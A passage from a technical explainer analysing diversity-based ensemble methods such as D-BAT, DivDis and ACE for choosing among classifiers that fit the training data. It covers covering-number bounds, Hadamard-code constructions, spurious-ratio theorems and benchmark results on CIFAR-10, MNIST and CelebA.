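Even spacing nearly minimizes the total. The minimum is about 1.19 bits, with the inner heads at roughly 25 and 65 degrees. At those angles the worst-case disagreement is about 11 percent, so minimizing this penalty covers the set reasonably well, but not as well as the best possible 6.25 percent.

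D-BAT is closer to the linear case. When Pagliardini and colleagues train more than two heads, they average each new head's penalties against all the earlier ones. If every head is equally confident on every target input, a pair's penalty has one value where the heads agree and another where they disagree, so its average over the inputs is linear in how often they agree. Suppose the first head is on the diagonal and each later head minimises this penalty exactly. The second head goes to one end of the quarter turn, the third goes to the other end, and every later head goes to one of those ends, so adding heads after the third leaves the worst-case disagreement at 12.5 percent.

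Real D-BAT heads can vary their confidence, so they need not behave exactly like this. When two earlier heads predict opposite classes with 90 percent confidence, a new head's average penalty is 0.96 if it agrees with either one at the same confidence, but 0.69 if it assigns each class a probability of 50 percent.

Crowding heads at the extremes is harmless if the intended rule is there too, as it is in Lee and colleagues' task, where the true boundary is the vertical axis. A linear penalty fails when the intended rule lies between the extremes.

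### Many free dimensions

On the quarter turn, the training data leave only the angle of the line undetermined. Real models have many more undetermined quantities. Suppose the target inputs vary in $d$ dimensions in which the training inputs did not vary, and are spread evenly over all directions. The training data then don't constrain a linear head's weights in those dimensions, so its boundary can face in any direction. Two heads again disagree on a share of the target data equal to the angle between their directions divided by 180 degrees.

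*Convex Set Disjointness, Distributed Learning of Halfspaces, and LP Feasibility* (2019) applies Haussler's result to flat boundaries and gives a covering of roughly $(1/\varepsilon)^d$ members when the VC dimension is $d$. At 10 percent disagreement ($\varepsilon = 0.1$), each extra dimension multiplies that number by about ten. This is an upper bound, so fewer heads may be enough.

A result by Zhang (2013), in *Rank-Extreme Association of Gaussian Vectors and Low-Rank Detection*, shows that exponential growth is unavoidable here. Take any $K$ directions in $d$ dimensions and draw the intended direction at random. For large $K$, the best cosine between the intended direction and any of the $K$ directions is almost certainly no more than about

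$$\sqrt{1 - K^{-2/(d-1)}} \;\approx\; \sqrt{\frac{2\ln K}{d}},$$

where the approximation holds when $d$ is much larger than $\ln K$. Directions chosen at random achieve this bound. The explanation is geometric. The directions within a small angle $\theta$ of a head form a cap on a sphere, and the cap's share of the sphere shrinks like $\theta^{d-1}$.

For 100 heads in 1,000 dimensions, the best cosine is about $\sqrt{9.21/1000} \approx 0.096$, an angle of about 84.5 degrees. The best head agrees with the intended rule on $1 - 84.5/180$, or about 53 percent, of the target data, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Placing the heads more carefully does not help with a typical intended direction, because the bound holds for every placement.

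Solving Zhang's formula for $K$ gives the number of heads needed to come within a disagreement $\varepsilon$:

$$K \approx \left(\frac{1}{\sin(180^\circ \times \varepsilon)}\right)^{d-1}.$$

The table applies this formula. The results are rough, and the true numbers are somewhat higher.

| Free dimensions | Heads for 30 percent disagreement | Heads for 10 percent disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 39,000 |
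| 20 | 56 | 4.9 billion |
| 50 | 32,000 | $10^{25}$ |
| 100 | 1.3 billion | $3 \times 10^{50}$ |

Comparing the heads with one another would not reveal the problem. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) makes precise the folklore that random vectors in high dimensions are almost always nearly orthogonal. Two random heads in 1,000 dimensions typically disagree on 49 to 51 percent of the target data, so their mutual information is close to zero. An ensemble of 100 such heads would score almost perfectly on the diversity term in DivDis, even though its best head is only 53 percent accurate.

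All of this assumes the intended direction could be anywhere. If designers have good reason to think it depends on only five of the 1,000 dimensions, and they know which five, they need to cover only those.

### Leaving the choice to chance

Covering numbers assume well-placed heads, which training the same network repeatedly from different random starting weights does not ensure. Lee and colleagues tested this with a three-dimensional version of their task and ensembles of two, three and five heads. Independently trained heads all relied on a roughly equal mix of the three input dimensions. DivDis heads differed much more from one another, and some came close to relying on a single dimension.

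Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HypoSpace*, work out how slowly repeated sampling covers a set when the sampler has favourites. Suppose $s$ favourite hypotheses have a combined probability of $\alpha$. After $N$ independent draws, the expected number of different hypotheses found is at most

$$s + N(1-\alpha).$$

If five hypotheses have 99 percent of the probability, a thousand draws yield at most 15 different hypotheses on average. Even if $M$ hypotheses are equally likely, $M$ draws yield only about 63 percent of them because some draws are repeats.

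Chen and colleagues tested language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on problems for which they could list every valid answer. In one task, the models had to propose stacks of blocks that matched a view from above. Many of the proposals were valid, but as the number of valid answers grew, the models repeated themselves more and found a smaller share of the full list. They conclude that the remedy is to change the sampling distribution, for example by lowering the probability of answers already given, because drawing more samples is not enough.

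### Always adding the farthest predictor

Farthest-first selection is a simple rule for choosing heads. It starts with any consistent predictor, then repeatedly adds the consistent predictor that is farthest from its nearest head. Teofilo Gonzalez showed in 1985 that the covering distance of $K$ heads chosen this way is at most twice the smallest that any $K$ heads could achieve.

Let $r$ be the covering distance after $K$ steps, and let $g$ be a predictor at distance $r$ from its nearest head. Each head was at least $r$ from all the earlier ones when the rule added it, since otherwise the rule would have picked $g$ instead. The $K$ heads and $g$ are therefore $K+1$ predictors that are all at least $r$ apart. Take any other choice of $K$ heads. Two of the $K+1$ predictors must share a nearest head, and that head is at least $r/2$ from one of them. The best possible covering distance is therefore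 at least $r/2$.

On the quarter turn, a rule that starts at 45 degrees next adds 0 and 90 degrees, then 22.5 and 67.5. With four heads, the covering distance is 12.5 percent, twice the best possible 6.25 percent. The fifth head reduces it to 6.25 percent, compared with the best possible 5 percent for five heads.

The same rule also guarantees that the smallest distance between any two selected points is at least half the largest possible. Maximising this distance is known as the Max-Min goal. According to *Local Search for Fair Max-Min Diversification* (2026), no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in general unless P = NP.

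Objectives based on average disagreement have no such guarantee. The proof requires each new head to be far from all the earlier ones, but an average can be high even if some heads are identical. On the quarter turn, total disagreement among an even number of heads $K$ is greatest when half of them are at each end. The covering distance is then 25 percent, which is $K$ times the best possible value of $1/(4K)$.

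This problem also arises when researchers select diverse items from databases. In *Diverse Data Selection under Fairness Constraints*, Moumoulidou, McGregor and Meliou (2020) give the example of choosing 14 sites for bike-sharing stations from 30 candidates in downtown Boston. Maximising the smallest distance between stations spreads them over the whole area, while maximising the total distance puts them on the outskirts. *DisC Diversity* (2012) also finds that maximising total distance selects items mostly from the edges of a dataset, and *GIST* (2024) notes that total distance is not very sensitive to duplicates.

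The problem also occurs with populations of reinforcement-learning agents. *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that agents in a few tight clusters can have an arbitrarily large average distance between them if the clusters are far enough apart. It proposes using the determinant of the matrix of similarities between agents instead. If two agents are identical, the matrix has two identical rows, so its determinant is zero however far away the other agents are.

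Farthest-first selection is hard to carry out with neural networks, because each step requires the farthest member of a consistent set that nobody can list. Training can only search for a distant member. If every new head is at least half as far from the existing heads as the farthest available predictor, the same proof still gives a factor of four instead of two. But nobody knows the greatest available distance for a neural network, so nobody can check whether the search reached half of it.

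The guarantee is also relative to the best that $K$ heads can do, which may be poor. If every labelling of 100 target inputs is possible, the ball-counting argument implies that some labelling differs from every head on at least 38 percent of the inputs, even with the best choice of 100 heads. The guarantee is twice this distance, so it is no better than 76 percent, which is weaker than the 50 percent that any head and its exact opposite provide.

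## Heads that disagree as much as possible and still all miss

The diversity penalties in DivDis and D-BAT compare the heads with one another, never with the intended hypothesis. Benoit and colleagues show in their Proposition 2 that, for $N$ target inputs and two classes, there is a set of $2N-1$ heads in which any two agree on at most half the inputs and none is right on more than half. With 1,000 target pictures, the set would have 1,999 heads, and even a perfect selector would return one no better than chance.

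The result assumes that the model class can express every labelling of the target inputs. As in the earlier counts, $N$ includes only inputs whose classification the training labels do not determine.

### Heads as codewords

The proof borrows from coding theory, which studies how to send messages over noisy channels. The sender and receiver agree on a list of binary strings, called codewords, that differ from one another in many positions. If noise changes a few bits, the receiver can still work out which codeword the sender chose.

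A head's outputs on $N$ target inputs form a string of $N$ bits, with 1 for "cow" and 0 for "camel". Coding theorists call such a string a codeword and a list of them a code, so an ensemble is a code. The Hamming distance between two codewords is the number of positions in which they differ, so the disagreement between two heads is their Hamming distance divided by $N$. The intended hypothesis $f^*$ is a string too, and a head's accuracy is 1 minus its disagreement with $f^*$.

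Benoit and colleagues use the Hadamard code, which comes from a Hadamard matrix. This is a square grid of $+1$s and $-1$s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. James Joseph Sylvester found in 1867 that any such matrix $H$ yields one twice the size:

$$\begin{pmatrix} H & H \\ H & -H \end{pmatrix}.$$

Two rows of the large matrix that come from different rows of $H$ agree in half the positions on each side. Two rows that come from the same row of $H$ agree everywhere on the left and nowhere on the right. Repeated doubling from the single entry $+1$ gives matrices of size 2, 4, 8 and so on. The Hadamard code of length $N$ has $2N$ codewords, which are the $N$ rows and their opposites. Opposite codewords differ in all $N$ positions, and any other two differ in $N/2$.

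The rest of the proof is short:

1. Pick any codeword and note the positions in which it differs from $f^*$.
2. Flip the bits in those positions in every codeword. The chosen codeword becomes $f^*$. The distances between codewords stay the same, because flipping a position in two strings does not change whether they match there.
3. Every other codeword now differs from $f^*$ in at least $N/2$ positions, so it is right on at most half the inputs.
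4. Delete $f^*$. The $2N-1$ codewords that remain are the heads.

### Four target pictures

Suppose the target data are three cows on sand followed by one camel on grass, so the intended labelling is 1110. The codeword 0000 differs from it in the first three positions. Flipping those positions in all eight codewords gives the following.

| Codeword | After flipping | Correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
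| 0000 | 1110 | 4 (the intended labelling, which the proof deletes) |
| 0101 | 1011 | 2 |
| 0011 | 1101 | 2 |
| 0110 | 1000 | 2 |
| 1111 | 0001 | 0 |
| 1010 | 0100 | 2 |
| 1100 | 0010 | 2 |
| 1001 | 0111 | 2 |

Six of the seven heads are 50 percent accurate. The seventh gives the opposite of the intended label on every picture, so a designer with a few target labels could notice this and reverse it. Deleting that head too removes this option, because each of the remaining $2N-2$ heads is right on exactly half the inputs, and reversing it would not improve its accuracy.

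### Which numbers of inputs and classes work

Benoit and colleagues state the proposition for any number of target inputs, but the proof needs a Hadamard matrix of size $N$. The proposition is false for three pictures. It implies that five heads exist, but any five labellings of three pictures include two that match on the first two pictures, so those two agree on more than half of the pictures.

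Hadamard matrices exist only at sizes 1, 2 and multiples of 4 (Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues, 2026, *Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices*). Mathematicians conjecture that one exists at every multiple of 4. They have had a matrix for each multiple below 2,000 since August 2026, and the smallest open case is 2,396. Sylvester's doubling construction gives a matrix at every power of two. If the target set is large, leaving out a few inputs gives a size that works and barely changes the percentages.

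Proposition 3 extends the result to $q$ classes, where $q$ is prime and $N$ is a power of $q$. There are then $qN-1$ heads, each with accuracy at most $1/q$. Any two of them agree on at most $1/q$ of the inputs.

A small example has three classes and three inputs, each numbered 0, 1 and 2. For each choice of $a$ and $b$ from these numbers, one head assigns input $x$ to the class given by the remainder when $ax+b$ is divided by 3, which gives nine heads. Two heads with different values of $a$ agree on exactly one input, and two that share $a$ but not $b$ agree on none. If one of the nine is the intended labelling, six of the others are right on exactly one input and two are right on none. The example can be adapted to any other intended labelling, because adding the same amount to every head's class at a given input leaves their agreements unchanged, as flipping every head's class does when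 there are two classes.

The number of classes can be any prime power, not only a prime, because the same arithmetic works in any finite field and a finite field exists for every prime power. The construction therefore also covers four, eight or nine classes, but not ten. *Highly nonlinear functions over finite fields* (Schmidt, 2019) analyses these more general codes.

### What one more head guarantees

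In the two-class case, $2N-1$ is the largest number of heads for which this can happen. The reason is the Plotkin bound, which limits how many codewords can all be far apart. *An Explication of Optimal Equidistant Codes* states it as follows: the 2026 paper considers $m$ codewords of length $n$, every two of which differ in at least $d$ positions. If $d > n/2$, then

$$m \le \frac{2d}{2d-n}.$$

The bound follows from counting disagreements one input at a time. If $z$ heads output "cow" on an input and $m-z$ output "camel", then $z(m-z)$ pairs disagree there, which is at most $m^2/4$. The total over all $n$ inputs is therefore at most $nm^2/4$. There are $m(m-1)/2$ pairs, and each disagrees on at least $d$ inputs, so the total is also at least $dm(m-1)/2$. Combining these two inequalities and rearranging gives the bound.

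Here the required distance is exactly $N/2$, which makes the denominator zero, so the bound can't be applied directly to all the heads. The heads that output "cow" on the first input agree there, so all their disagreements fall on the other $N-1$ inputs. Putting $n = N-1$ and $d = N/2$ into the bound gives at most $N$ such heads. The same holds for the heads that output "camel", so there are at most $2N$ heads in all. *Perfect Combinatorial Structures in Coding Theory and Cryptography* (2026) calls these half-sized codes Hadamard codes and notes that they attain the Plotkin bound.

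Adding another labelling to an ensemble of $2N$ heads that meets the agreement limit would therefore exceed that limit. So either the ensemble contains the intended labelling, or some head agrees with it on more than half the inputs.

The improvement over chance may be tiny. For each of the $N$ rows of the Hadamard matrix, let $c_i$ be the number of inputs on which the row agrees with $f^*$ minus the number on which it disagrees. Because the rows are orthogonal, $\sum_i c_i^2 = N^2$. At least one $c_i$ is therefore $\sqrt N$ or more in size, and that row or its opposite is right on at least

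$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2\sqrt N}$$

of the inputs.

For many lengths no better guarantee is possible. When $N = 2^n$, Sylvester's version of the code is the first-order Reed–Muller code in $n$ variables. *The covering radius of the first-order Reed-Muller code in nine variables* (Li, 2026) defines the code's covering radius as the largest distance from any string to the nearest codeword. Dividing this radius by $N$ gives the covering distance of the $2N$ heads. For even $n$ the radius is $2^{n-1} - 2^{n/2-1}$, which *Asymptotically optimal Boolean functions* (Schmidt, 2017) derives from the existence of "bent" functions, which are labellings for which every $c_i$ has size $\sqrt N$.

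If sixteen inputs are numbered in binary from 0000 to 1111, one bent labelling assigns 1 to the inputs with 11 in exactly one half of their number and 0 to the rest. Each of the 32 heads in the code matches this labelling on six or ten inputs.

| Target inputs | Heads in the full code | Best head's accuracy on the worst labelling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 75 percent |
| 16 | 32 | 62.5 percent |
| 64 | 128 | 56.3 percent |
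| 256 | 512 | 53.1 percent |
| 512 | 1,024 | 52.7 percent |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | 51.6 percent |

The row for 512 inputs relies on a result from autumn 2026. Mathematicians had already narrowed the covering radius to 242, 243 or 244, and several groups then proved that it is 242, among them Li and, separately, Wang, Lou and Wang (2026), in *The Covering Radius of the Reed–Muller Code RM(1,9) is 242*. The best head is therefore guaranteed only 270 correct outputs out of 512. The exact radius is still unknown for larger odd $n$, but Schmidt proved that the guarantee's margin over 50 percent approaches $1/(2\sqrt N)$ in those cases too.

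These are worst cases. For a random labelling of 1,024 inputs, a rough calculation gives the best of the 2,048 heads an accuracy of about 55 percent, which is still too low for a useful classifier.

### Whether these heads minimise the training objectives

Proposition 2 limits how much any two heads can agree, but the training methods minimise a slightly different quantity. The following checks are not from the paper.

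If all heads are equally confident, a D-BAT penalty summed over all pairs depends only on their total agreement. The counting step in the Plotkin proof shows that total agreement is lowest when the heads split as evenly as possible on every target input. The heads in the full Hadamard code split $N$ to $N$ on each input, since every head has its opposite in the code. Deleting one head leaves a split of $N$ to $N-1$, the most even split possible for an odd number of heads. The ensemble in the proposition therefore minimizes the summed penalty among all sets of $2N-1$ equally confident heads. D-BAT itself trains heads one at a time and is not guaranteed to find this ensemble.

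The same ensemble does badly on the DivDis objective because it contains $N-1$ pairs of opposites, which have the highest possible mutual information. A smaller set avoids these pairs. Suppose the intended labelling puts half the target inputs in each class, and the designers expect that balance. Sylvester's matrix has one constant row. Each of the other rows is half $+1$ and half $-1$, and any two of them are independent. With the target inputs suitably ordered, one of these rows is the intended labelling. Removing it and the constant row leaves $N-2$ heads with the right balance of labels and no mutual information, so both of the DivDis terms that use target data are zero. Each of these heads is right on exactly half the target inputs. For example, with two cows and two camels, the intended labelling is 1100 and the two heads are 1010 and 1001.

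Ensembles whose heads all miss the intended labelling are not rare among equally diverse ones. Flipping every head's labels on the same target inputs leaves all pairwise agreements unchanged. With 100 target inputs, the 199 heads of Proposition 2 therefore belong to a family of $2^{100}$ ensembles with the same total agreement, one for each choice of inputs to flip. At most about 3 in $10^{15}$ of these ensembles have any head within 10 percent of the intended labelling, so a low diversity loss is very weak evidence that an ensemble contains the intended hypothesis.

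### Whether training would produce them

It does not follow that diverse training fails in practice. The count above gives every labelling equal weight, and a training procedure does not.

A restricted model class may rule out the bad ensemble. Among the lines in the quarter-turn task, only the horizontal and vertical axes disagree on half the target data, so at most two heads can meet the agreement limit. If the intended boundary is the vertical axis, any two heads that meet the limit must include it. More generally, by Haussler's theorem, a class with a fixed VC dimension can contain at most a fixed number of such heads, however many target inputs there are, though this gives less protection with large neural networks.

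Even when a network can represent the Hadamard heads, gradient descent may be very unlikely to reach them. Benoit and colleagues checked whether trained heads resemble arbitrary labellings. They labelled pictures using a head, trained two new networks on those labels from different starting weights, and measured how often the two agreed on held-out pictures. Networks tend to agree when the labels follow a pattern they learn easily.

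The pictures came from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and the intended task was to separate five of the classes from the other five. Networks trained from scratch on the intended labels agreed with each other on 83 percent of held-out pictures, while those trained on random labels agreed on 63 percent. When the labels came from D-BAT and DivDis heads, agreement was 82 and 81 percent. The trained heads' labels were therefore far from random, whereas one would expect a Hadamard head's labels to look random if the order of the pictures had no meaning.

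The D-BAT heads still reached only 60.1 percent accuracy on the task, and the DivDis heads only 57.3 percent, where guessing gives 50. Networks readily learn many patterns besides the intended one, and both methods had found some of those.

Benoit and colleagues also point out that two heads were enough in most of the successful experiments by Lee, Pagliardini and their colleagues, although the target data had far more than two inputs. Disagreement alone cannot explain those successes, so the networks' inductive bias must have favoured the intended rule over almost all the other labellings that disagreement permits.

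## What two disagreement objectives provably find when there are two features

When a task has only two features that fit the training labels, disagreement can be enough to find the intended one. Proofs of this exist for both D-BAT and DivDis, but the two methods need different target data. The most important property of that data is how often the two features agree on it.

### One head for each feature

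Theorem 3.1 of Pagliardini and colleagues concerns inputs with two yes/no features, $c$ and $s$, such as the colour and shape of an object. In training, both features always equal the label, which is 0 for half the examples and 1 for the other half. By the theorem, if D-BAT's first head has learned to output $c$ and ignore $s$, its second head will output $s$ and ignore $c$, as long as the target data contain inputs on which the features differ.

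The proof is short. The features differ on two kinds of input, and the proof gives each a weight of one half. When $c = 1$ and $s = 0$, the first head is certain of label 1, so the probability that the heads disagree is whatever the second head assigns to label 0. When $c = 0$ and $s = 1$, it is whatever the second head assigns to label 1. The average penalty for agreement is therefore

$$-\tfrac12 \log p_2(0 \mid c{=}1, s{=}0) \;-\; \tfrac12 \log p_2(1 \mid c{=}0, s{=}1).$$

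This is zero only if both probabilities are 1, so the second head outputs $s$ on both kinds of input. On the other two kinds, where the features match, it must reproduce the training labels, which also equal $s$.

Four rules fit the training labels. The penalty excludes two of them, AND and OR, because each agrees with the first head on one of the two kinds of input where the features differ. One of the two heads is then exactly the intended hypothesis, whichever feature the designers meant.

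### Inputs on which the features match

If the second head disagreed with the first on inputs whose two features match, it would contradict the training labels. The proof therefore averages the penalty only over inputs whose features differ, and separately requires the two heads to agree on all training inputs.

The theorem is worded more loosely than its proof. It describes the target data as uniform over all combinations of $c$, $s$ and label that never occur in training. Two of these six combinations have matching features, so on a literal reading a third of the target inputs would be indistinguishable from training inputs, and a second head that fitted the training labels with certainty would incur an infinite penalty on them. The proof therefore establishes the result for target data on which the features always differ.

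D-BAT itself has no separate requirement to agree on training inputs. It only weighs disagreement against fit, by the factor $\alpha$, so a head can give up some of one to gain the other. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, work out the best compromise for a model that can choose its output at every input independently. Let $p_S$ be the density of the training data at some input and $p_T$ the density of the target data there. If the first head gives the training label at that input, the best second head assigns this label a probability of

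$$\frac{1}{1 + \alpha\, p_T / p_S}.$$

The second head keeps the training label where $\alpha\, p_T$ is less than $p_S$, and predicts a different label where $\alpha\, p_T$ is greater. The formula is for a loss that Marchant and colleagues designed, but D-BAT's penalty is the same function when there are two classes and the first head is always certain.

Benoit and colleagues define the spurious ratio, $r$, as the share of target inputs on which a proxy rule and the intended rule agree. If the inputs with matching features have the same distribution in the training and target data, $p_T / p_S = r$ on those inputs. The second head therefore keeps the training labels when $\alpha r < 1$ and reverses them when $\alpha r > 1$. In the literal version of Theorem 3.1, $r$ is one third, so the second head still outputs $s$ everywhere if $\alpha$ is below 3, though at $\alpha = 1$ its confidence is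 only 75 percent where the features match. If $\alpha$ is above 3, it outputs the opposite of the first head on every input, including the training inputs.

If the heads were strictly required to fit the training labels, any ratio below 1 would work. The second head would have to agree with the first wherever the features match, and would disagree everywhere else.

### Lines through a square

Proposition 1 of Benoit and colleagues compares the two methods on the square task from Lee and colleagues, with lines through the centre as decision boundaries. The upper-left training corner has label 0, and the lower-right one has label 1. The intended rule gives label 1 to everything right of the vertical axis, and the proxy gives it to everything below the horizontal axis. The two rules agree in both training corners and disagree in the upper-right and lower-left corners.

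The proposition describes what the second head learns when the first head is fixed at the proxy. Benoit and colleagues use a version of DivDis that trains its heads one after another, as D-BAT does, so the two methods differ only in their disagreement losses.

| Target data | D-BAT's second head | Sequential DivDis's second head |
|---|---|---|
| Upper-right and lower-left corners only ($r = 0$) | Intended rule | Diagonal |
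| Whole square ($r = 0.5$) | Reverse of the proxy | Intended rule |

D-BAT's penalty is lowest when the heads disagree on every target input. At $r = 0$, the intended rule disagrees with the proxy throughout both target corners and fits the training data. Turning the line further past the vertical would keep the heads in disagreement on every target input, but the line would cut through the training corners and misclassify some points there.

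At $r = 0.5$, the target data include the training corners. The only linear classifier that disagrees with the proxy everywhere is the proxy with its labels swapped, which gets every training label wrong.

The proof that D-BAT nevertheless chooses it assumes that heads output only probabilities of 0 or 1. A single agreement then adds $-\log 0$ to the loss, which is infinite, so according to the proof the value of $\alpha$ makes no difference. But a head that is certain of the wrong label on a training example also has an infinite cross-entropy loss, so the argument works only with a training loss that is always finite. Benoit and colleagues add that with less extreme probabilities the result holds in practice when $\alpha$ is large enough.

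A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, gives the threshold. Suppose the first head is certain and the second is equally confident, though not certain, on every input. Minimising the D-BAT objective then amounts to minimising

$$\text{training error} \;+\; \alpha \times \text{share of target inputs on which the heads agree}.$$

On the whole square, the intended rule scores $0 + \alpha/2$, and the reverse of the proxy scores $1 + 0$. The reverse of the proxy has the lower score only if $\alpha > 2$, which is the condition $\alpha r > 1$ again.

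DivDis penalises mutual information, which is zero here when the heads agree on exactly half the target inputs. When the target data cover the whole square, the intended rule and the proxy agree in two of the four corners, so the intended rule meets this condition and fits the training data. When the target data fill only the two corners where the intended rule and the proxy disagree, DivDis penalises the pair. The best line then runs diagonally from the lower left to the upper right. It cuts both target corners in half, agrees with the proxy on one half of each, and does not cut the training corners. It gives both coordinates equal weight, so it is a mixed head.

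### Ratios between 0 and one half

For intermediate ratios, Benoit and colleagues widen both target regions by a strip of width $w = r/(1-r)$, extending the upper-right corner to the left and the lower-left corner to the right. Each corner is a unit square, so each widened region has area $1 + w$, and the strip makes up a fraction $r$ of that area.

This is enough to calculate where sequential DivDis puts its second boundary. Suppose the boundary leans to the right of the vertical axis and meets the top of the square at a distance $t$ from it. In the upper region, the second head then agrees with the proxy on the strip and on a triangle of area $t/2$. DivDis requires this to be half the region:

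$$w + \frac{t}{2} = \frac{1+w}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t = 1 - w = \frac{1-2r}{1-r}.$$

The lower region gives the same equation. Measured from the horizontal axis, the angle of the boundary is therefore

$$\beta(r) = \frac{\pi}{2} - \arctan\!\left(\frac{1-2r}{1-r}\right),$$

which is the formula that Benoit and colleagues give. On the full square, the second head is wrong in two triangles with a combined area of $t$. The square has an area of 4, so the accuracy is $1 - t/4$.

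| Spurious ratio | Angle of the boundary | Accuracy on the full square | Accuracy on the target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45° | 75 percent | 50 percent |
| 0.1 | 48° | 78 percent | 60 percent |
| 0.25 | 56° | 83 percent | 75 percent |
| 0.4 | 72° | 92 percent | 90 percent |
| 0.5 | 90° | 100 percent | 100 percent |

The last column equals $\tfrac12 + r$, and this holds for other kinds of classifier too, however flexible. A head that follows the training labels agrees with both rules on the share $r$ of target inputs where the rules match. To agree with the proxy on half the target data, it must also match the proxy on a further share $\tfrac12 - r$ where the rules differ, so it is wrong on those inputs. When $r = 0$, a second head that meets DivDis's condition exactly is therefore right on only half the target data.

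The proof for D-BAT implies that the second head jumps to the reverse of the proxy as soon as $r$ is above zero. In experiments with 500 training points and 5,000 target points, the boundary turned gradually instead. Benoit and colleagues attribute the difference to the sample, which contains only some of the points in the regions where the two rules agree.

They then replaced the linear classifiers with a small neural network. D-BAT found the intended rule only at $r = 0$. Its second head misclassified training points at $r = 0.25$ and $r = 0.5$. Sequential DivDis found the intended rule at $r = 0.5$. The original DivDis, which trains two linear heads with neither fixed in advance, found both the proxy and the intended rule at $r = 0.5$ but missed the intended rule at $r = 0$.

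### Digits joined to vehicles

Benoit and colleagues checked the pattern on images that join an MNIST handwritten digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph of a car or truck. In training, a 0 always appeared with a car and a 1 with a truck. The intended rule uses the vehicle, and the proxy uses the digit, which is easier to learn. In the target data, they varied how often the digits and vehicles were paired as in training. They then tested the better head on new images in which the digit carried no information about the vehicle.

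D-BAT did best at a ratio of 0 and DivDis at 0.5, as in the square. A method's accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the ratio moved away from its best value. As the ratio approached 1, both methods fell to chance, because the target data then contained almost no images on which the two rules differed. Joining the digits to pictures of coats and dresses gave a similar pattern.

These experiments used large penalty weights, 5 for D-BAT and 50 for DivDis. Lowering the D-BAT weight did not help, although the condition $\alpha r > 1$ suggests that 5 is too high at any ratio above 0.2. Larger weights generally gave better accuracy, and choosing the best weight for each ratio left the pattern unchanged.

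D-BAT can still work at a ratio of 0.5. Pagliardini and colleagues had tested it on similar joined images, using unlabelled target data with randomly chosen digits, which gives that ratio. The better of two D-BAT heads reached 73.3 percent on cars and trucks and 94.8 percent on coats and dresses, while ordinary training gave 50.0 and 52.9 percent. Reversing the proxy would have scored 50 percent on both. Proposition 1 is therefore a better guide to which ratios suit each method than to the accuracy of a trained network.

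The effect was also much smaller on CelebA, a large set of celebrity photographs, where the intended feature was hair colour and the proxy was gender.

| Method | $r = 0$ | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | 84.6 percent | 82.8 percent | 74.6 percent |
| Sequential DivDis | 84.8 percent | 86.1 percent | 73.2 percent |

Each method again did best at its predicted ratio, but changing $r$ between 0 and 0.5 lowered performance by less than two points. At $r = 0$, where D-BAT should do better in theory, the two methods performed equally well. Performance dropped much more at $r = 1$, where the target data never separate the two features.

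A later comparison on six image and text datasets, in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025), supports the same ordering. It varied the "mix rate", which is 1 minus the spurious ratio when there are two features. Averaged over the datasets, DivDis did best when the features disagreed on half the target data, and D-BAT did best when they disagreed on all of it.

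Their own method, ACE, requires disagreement on only part of the target data. Designers choose a minimum mix rate, and ACE trains the heads to disagree on that share of inputs, picking the ones where they already seem most likely to disagree. Heads that learn the intended rule and the proxy are then not penalized for agreeing on the rest. Designers need only a lower limit on the mix rate, but the results depend on the limit they choose. With a minimum of 0.5, ACE beat the other methods when the true rate was 0.5 or more and did poorly when it was lower. With a minimum of 0.1, it was best at a true rate of 0.1 and got worse as the rate rose.

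### When the assumptions fail

Both theorems assume the first head follows exactly one feature. If the first head in the setting of Theorem 3.1 instead computes the AND of the two features, it outputs 0 on both kinds of input where the features differ. D-BAT's second head must then output 1 on both, so it computes their OR, and neither head is the intended rule.

The square has the same weakness. Benoit and colleagues assume that ordinary training finds the proxy, but in the experiment by Lee and colleagues it found the diagonal. When D-BAT starts from the diagonal with $r = 0$, its objective does not favor the intended rule over the proxy, since each disagrees with the diagonal on half the target inputs. This may matter on real data too. D-BAT's median accuracy was low at every mix rate in the comparison by Daniels and colleagues, who suggest that this was because some of the datasets had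 no feature clearly simpler than the other.

A third feature also breaks the guarantee. Suppose a second proxy $u$ equals the label throughout training, the first head outputs $c$, and the intended rule is $s$. Six combinations of the three features never occur in training. D-BAT's second head can minimise its penalty by contradicting $c$ on all six, without misclassifying any training example. The resulting rule matches $s$ on four of the six but is wrong on the two where $c$ and $s$ agree and $u$ differs, because the training data no longer force the two heads to agree there. Making fit to the training data a strict requirement was enough with two features, but it does not help with three.

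Benoit and colleagues tested D-BAT with two proxies on a task that again splits the CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. One proxy labelling was easy for a simple fully connected network to learn, and the other suited ResNet18, a standard image network. Both matched the intended labels on every training picture. In each version of the target data, one proxy always contradicted the intended labels and the other agreed with them half the time.

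| Proxy that always contradicts the intended labels | Fully connected network | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| The one that suits the fully connected network | 89.2 percent | 56.7 percent |
| The one that suits ResNet18 | 55.4 percent | 77.0 percent |

D-BAT worked when the ratio was 0 for the proxy that the first head was likely to learn, but did little better than guessing when that ratio was 0.5. To choose suitable target data, a designer therefore has to know which proxy the network will learn first and how often that proxy agrees with the intended rule.

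The theorems also assume exact optimisation. Marchant and colleagues prove that minimising their disagreement loss achieves the best trade-off between fit and disagreement, but only with unlimited data and a model that can represent any function. They note that nobody has extended this kind of result to current deep networks. For DivDis, the proof also needs heads that make confident predictions. At $r = 0$, a head that fits the training data and assigns each class a probability of 50 percent on every target input has no mutual information with the first head, and its outputs have the expected balance. It satisfies the objective as well as the diagonal does, but it hasn't learned either feature's rule for the target inputs.

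## Heads that each mix the intended feature with proxies

When the target data contain two yes/no features in all four combinations equally often, DivDis has a single perfect solution, with one head for each feature. This is no longer true with three features, because four heads can fit every training label and be pairwise independent while each depends on all three features.

### Four majority votes

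Suppose each input has three features, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$. In training, all three always equal the label. In the target data, all eight combinations are equally common. The designers intended the label to represent $x_1$, so $x_2$ and $x_3$ are proxies. Each proxy agrees with $x_1$ on half the target data, which is the spurious ratio at which DivDis performed best with two features.

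One head outputs the majority of the three features. Each of the other three flips the sign of one feature before taking the majority:

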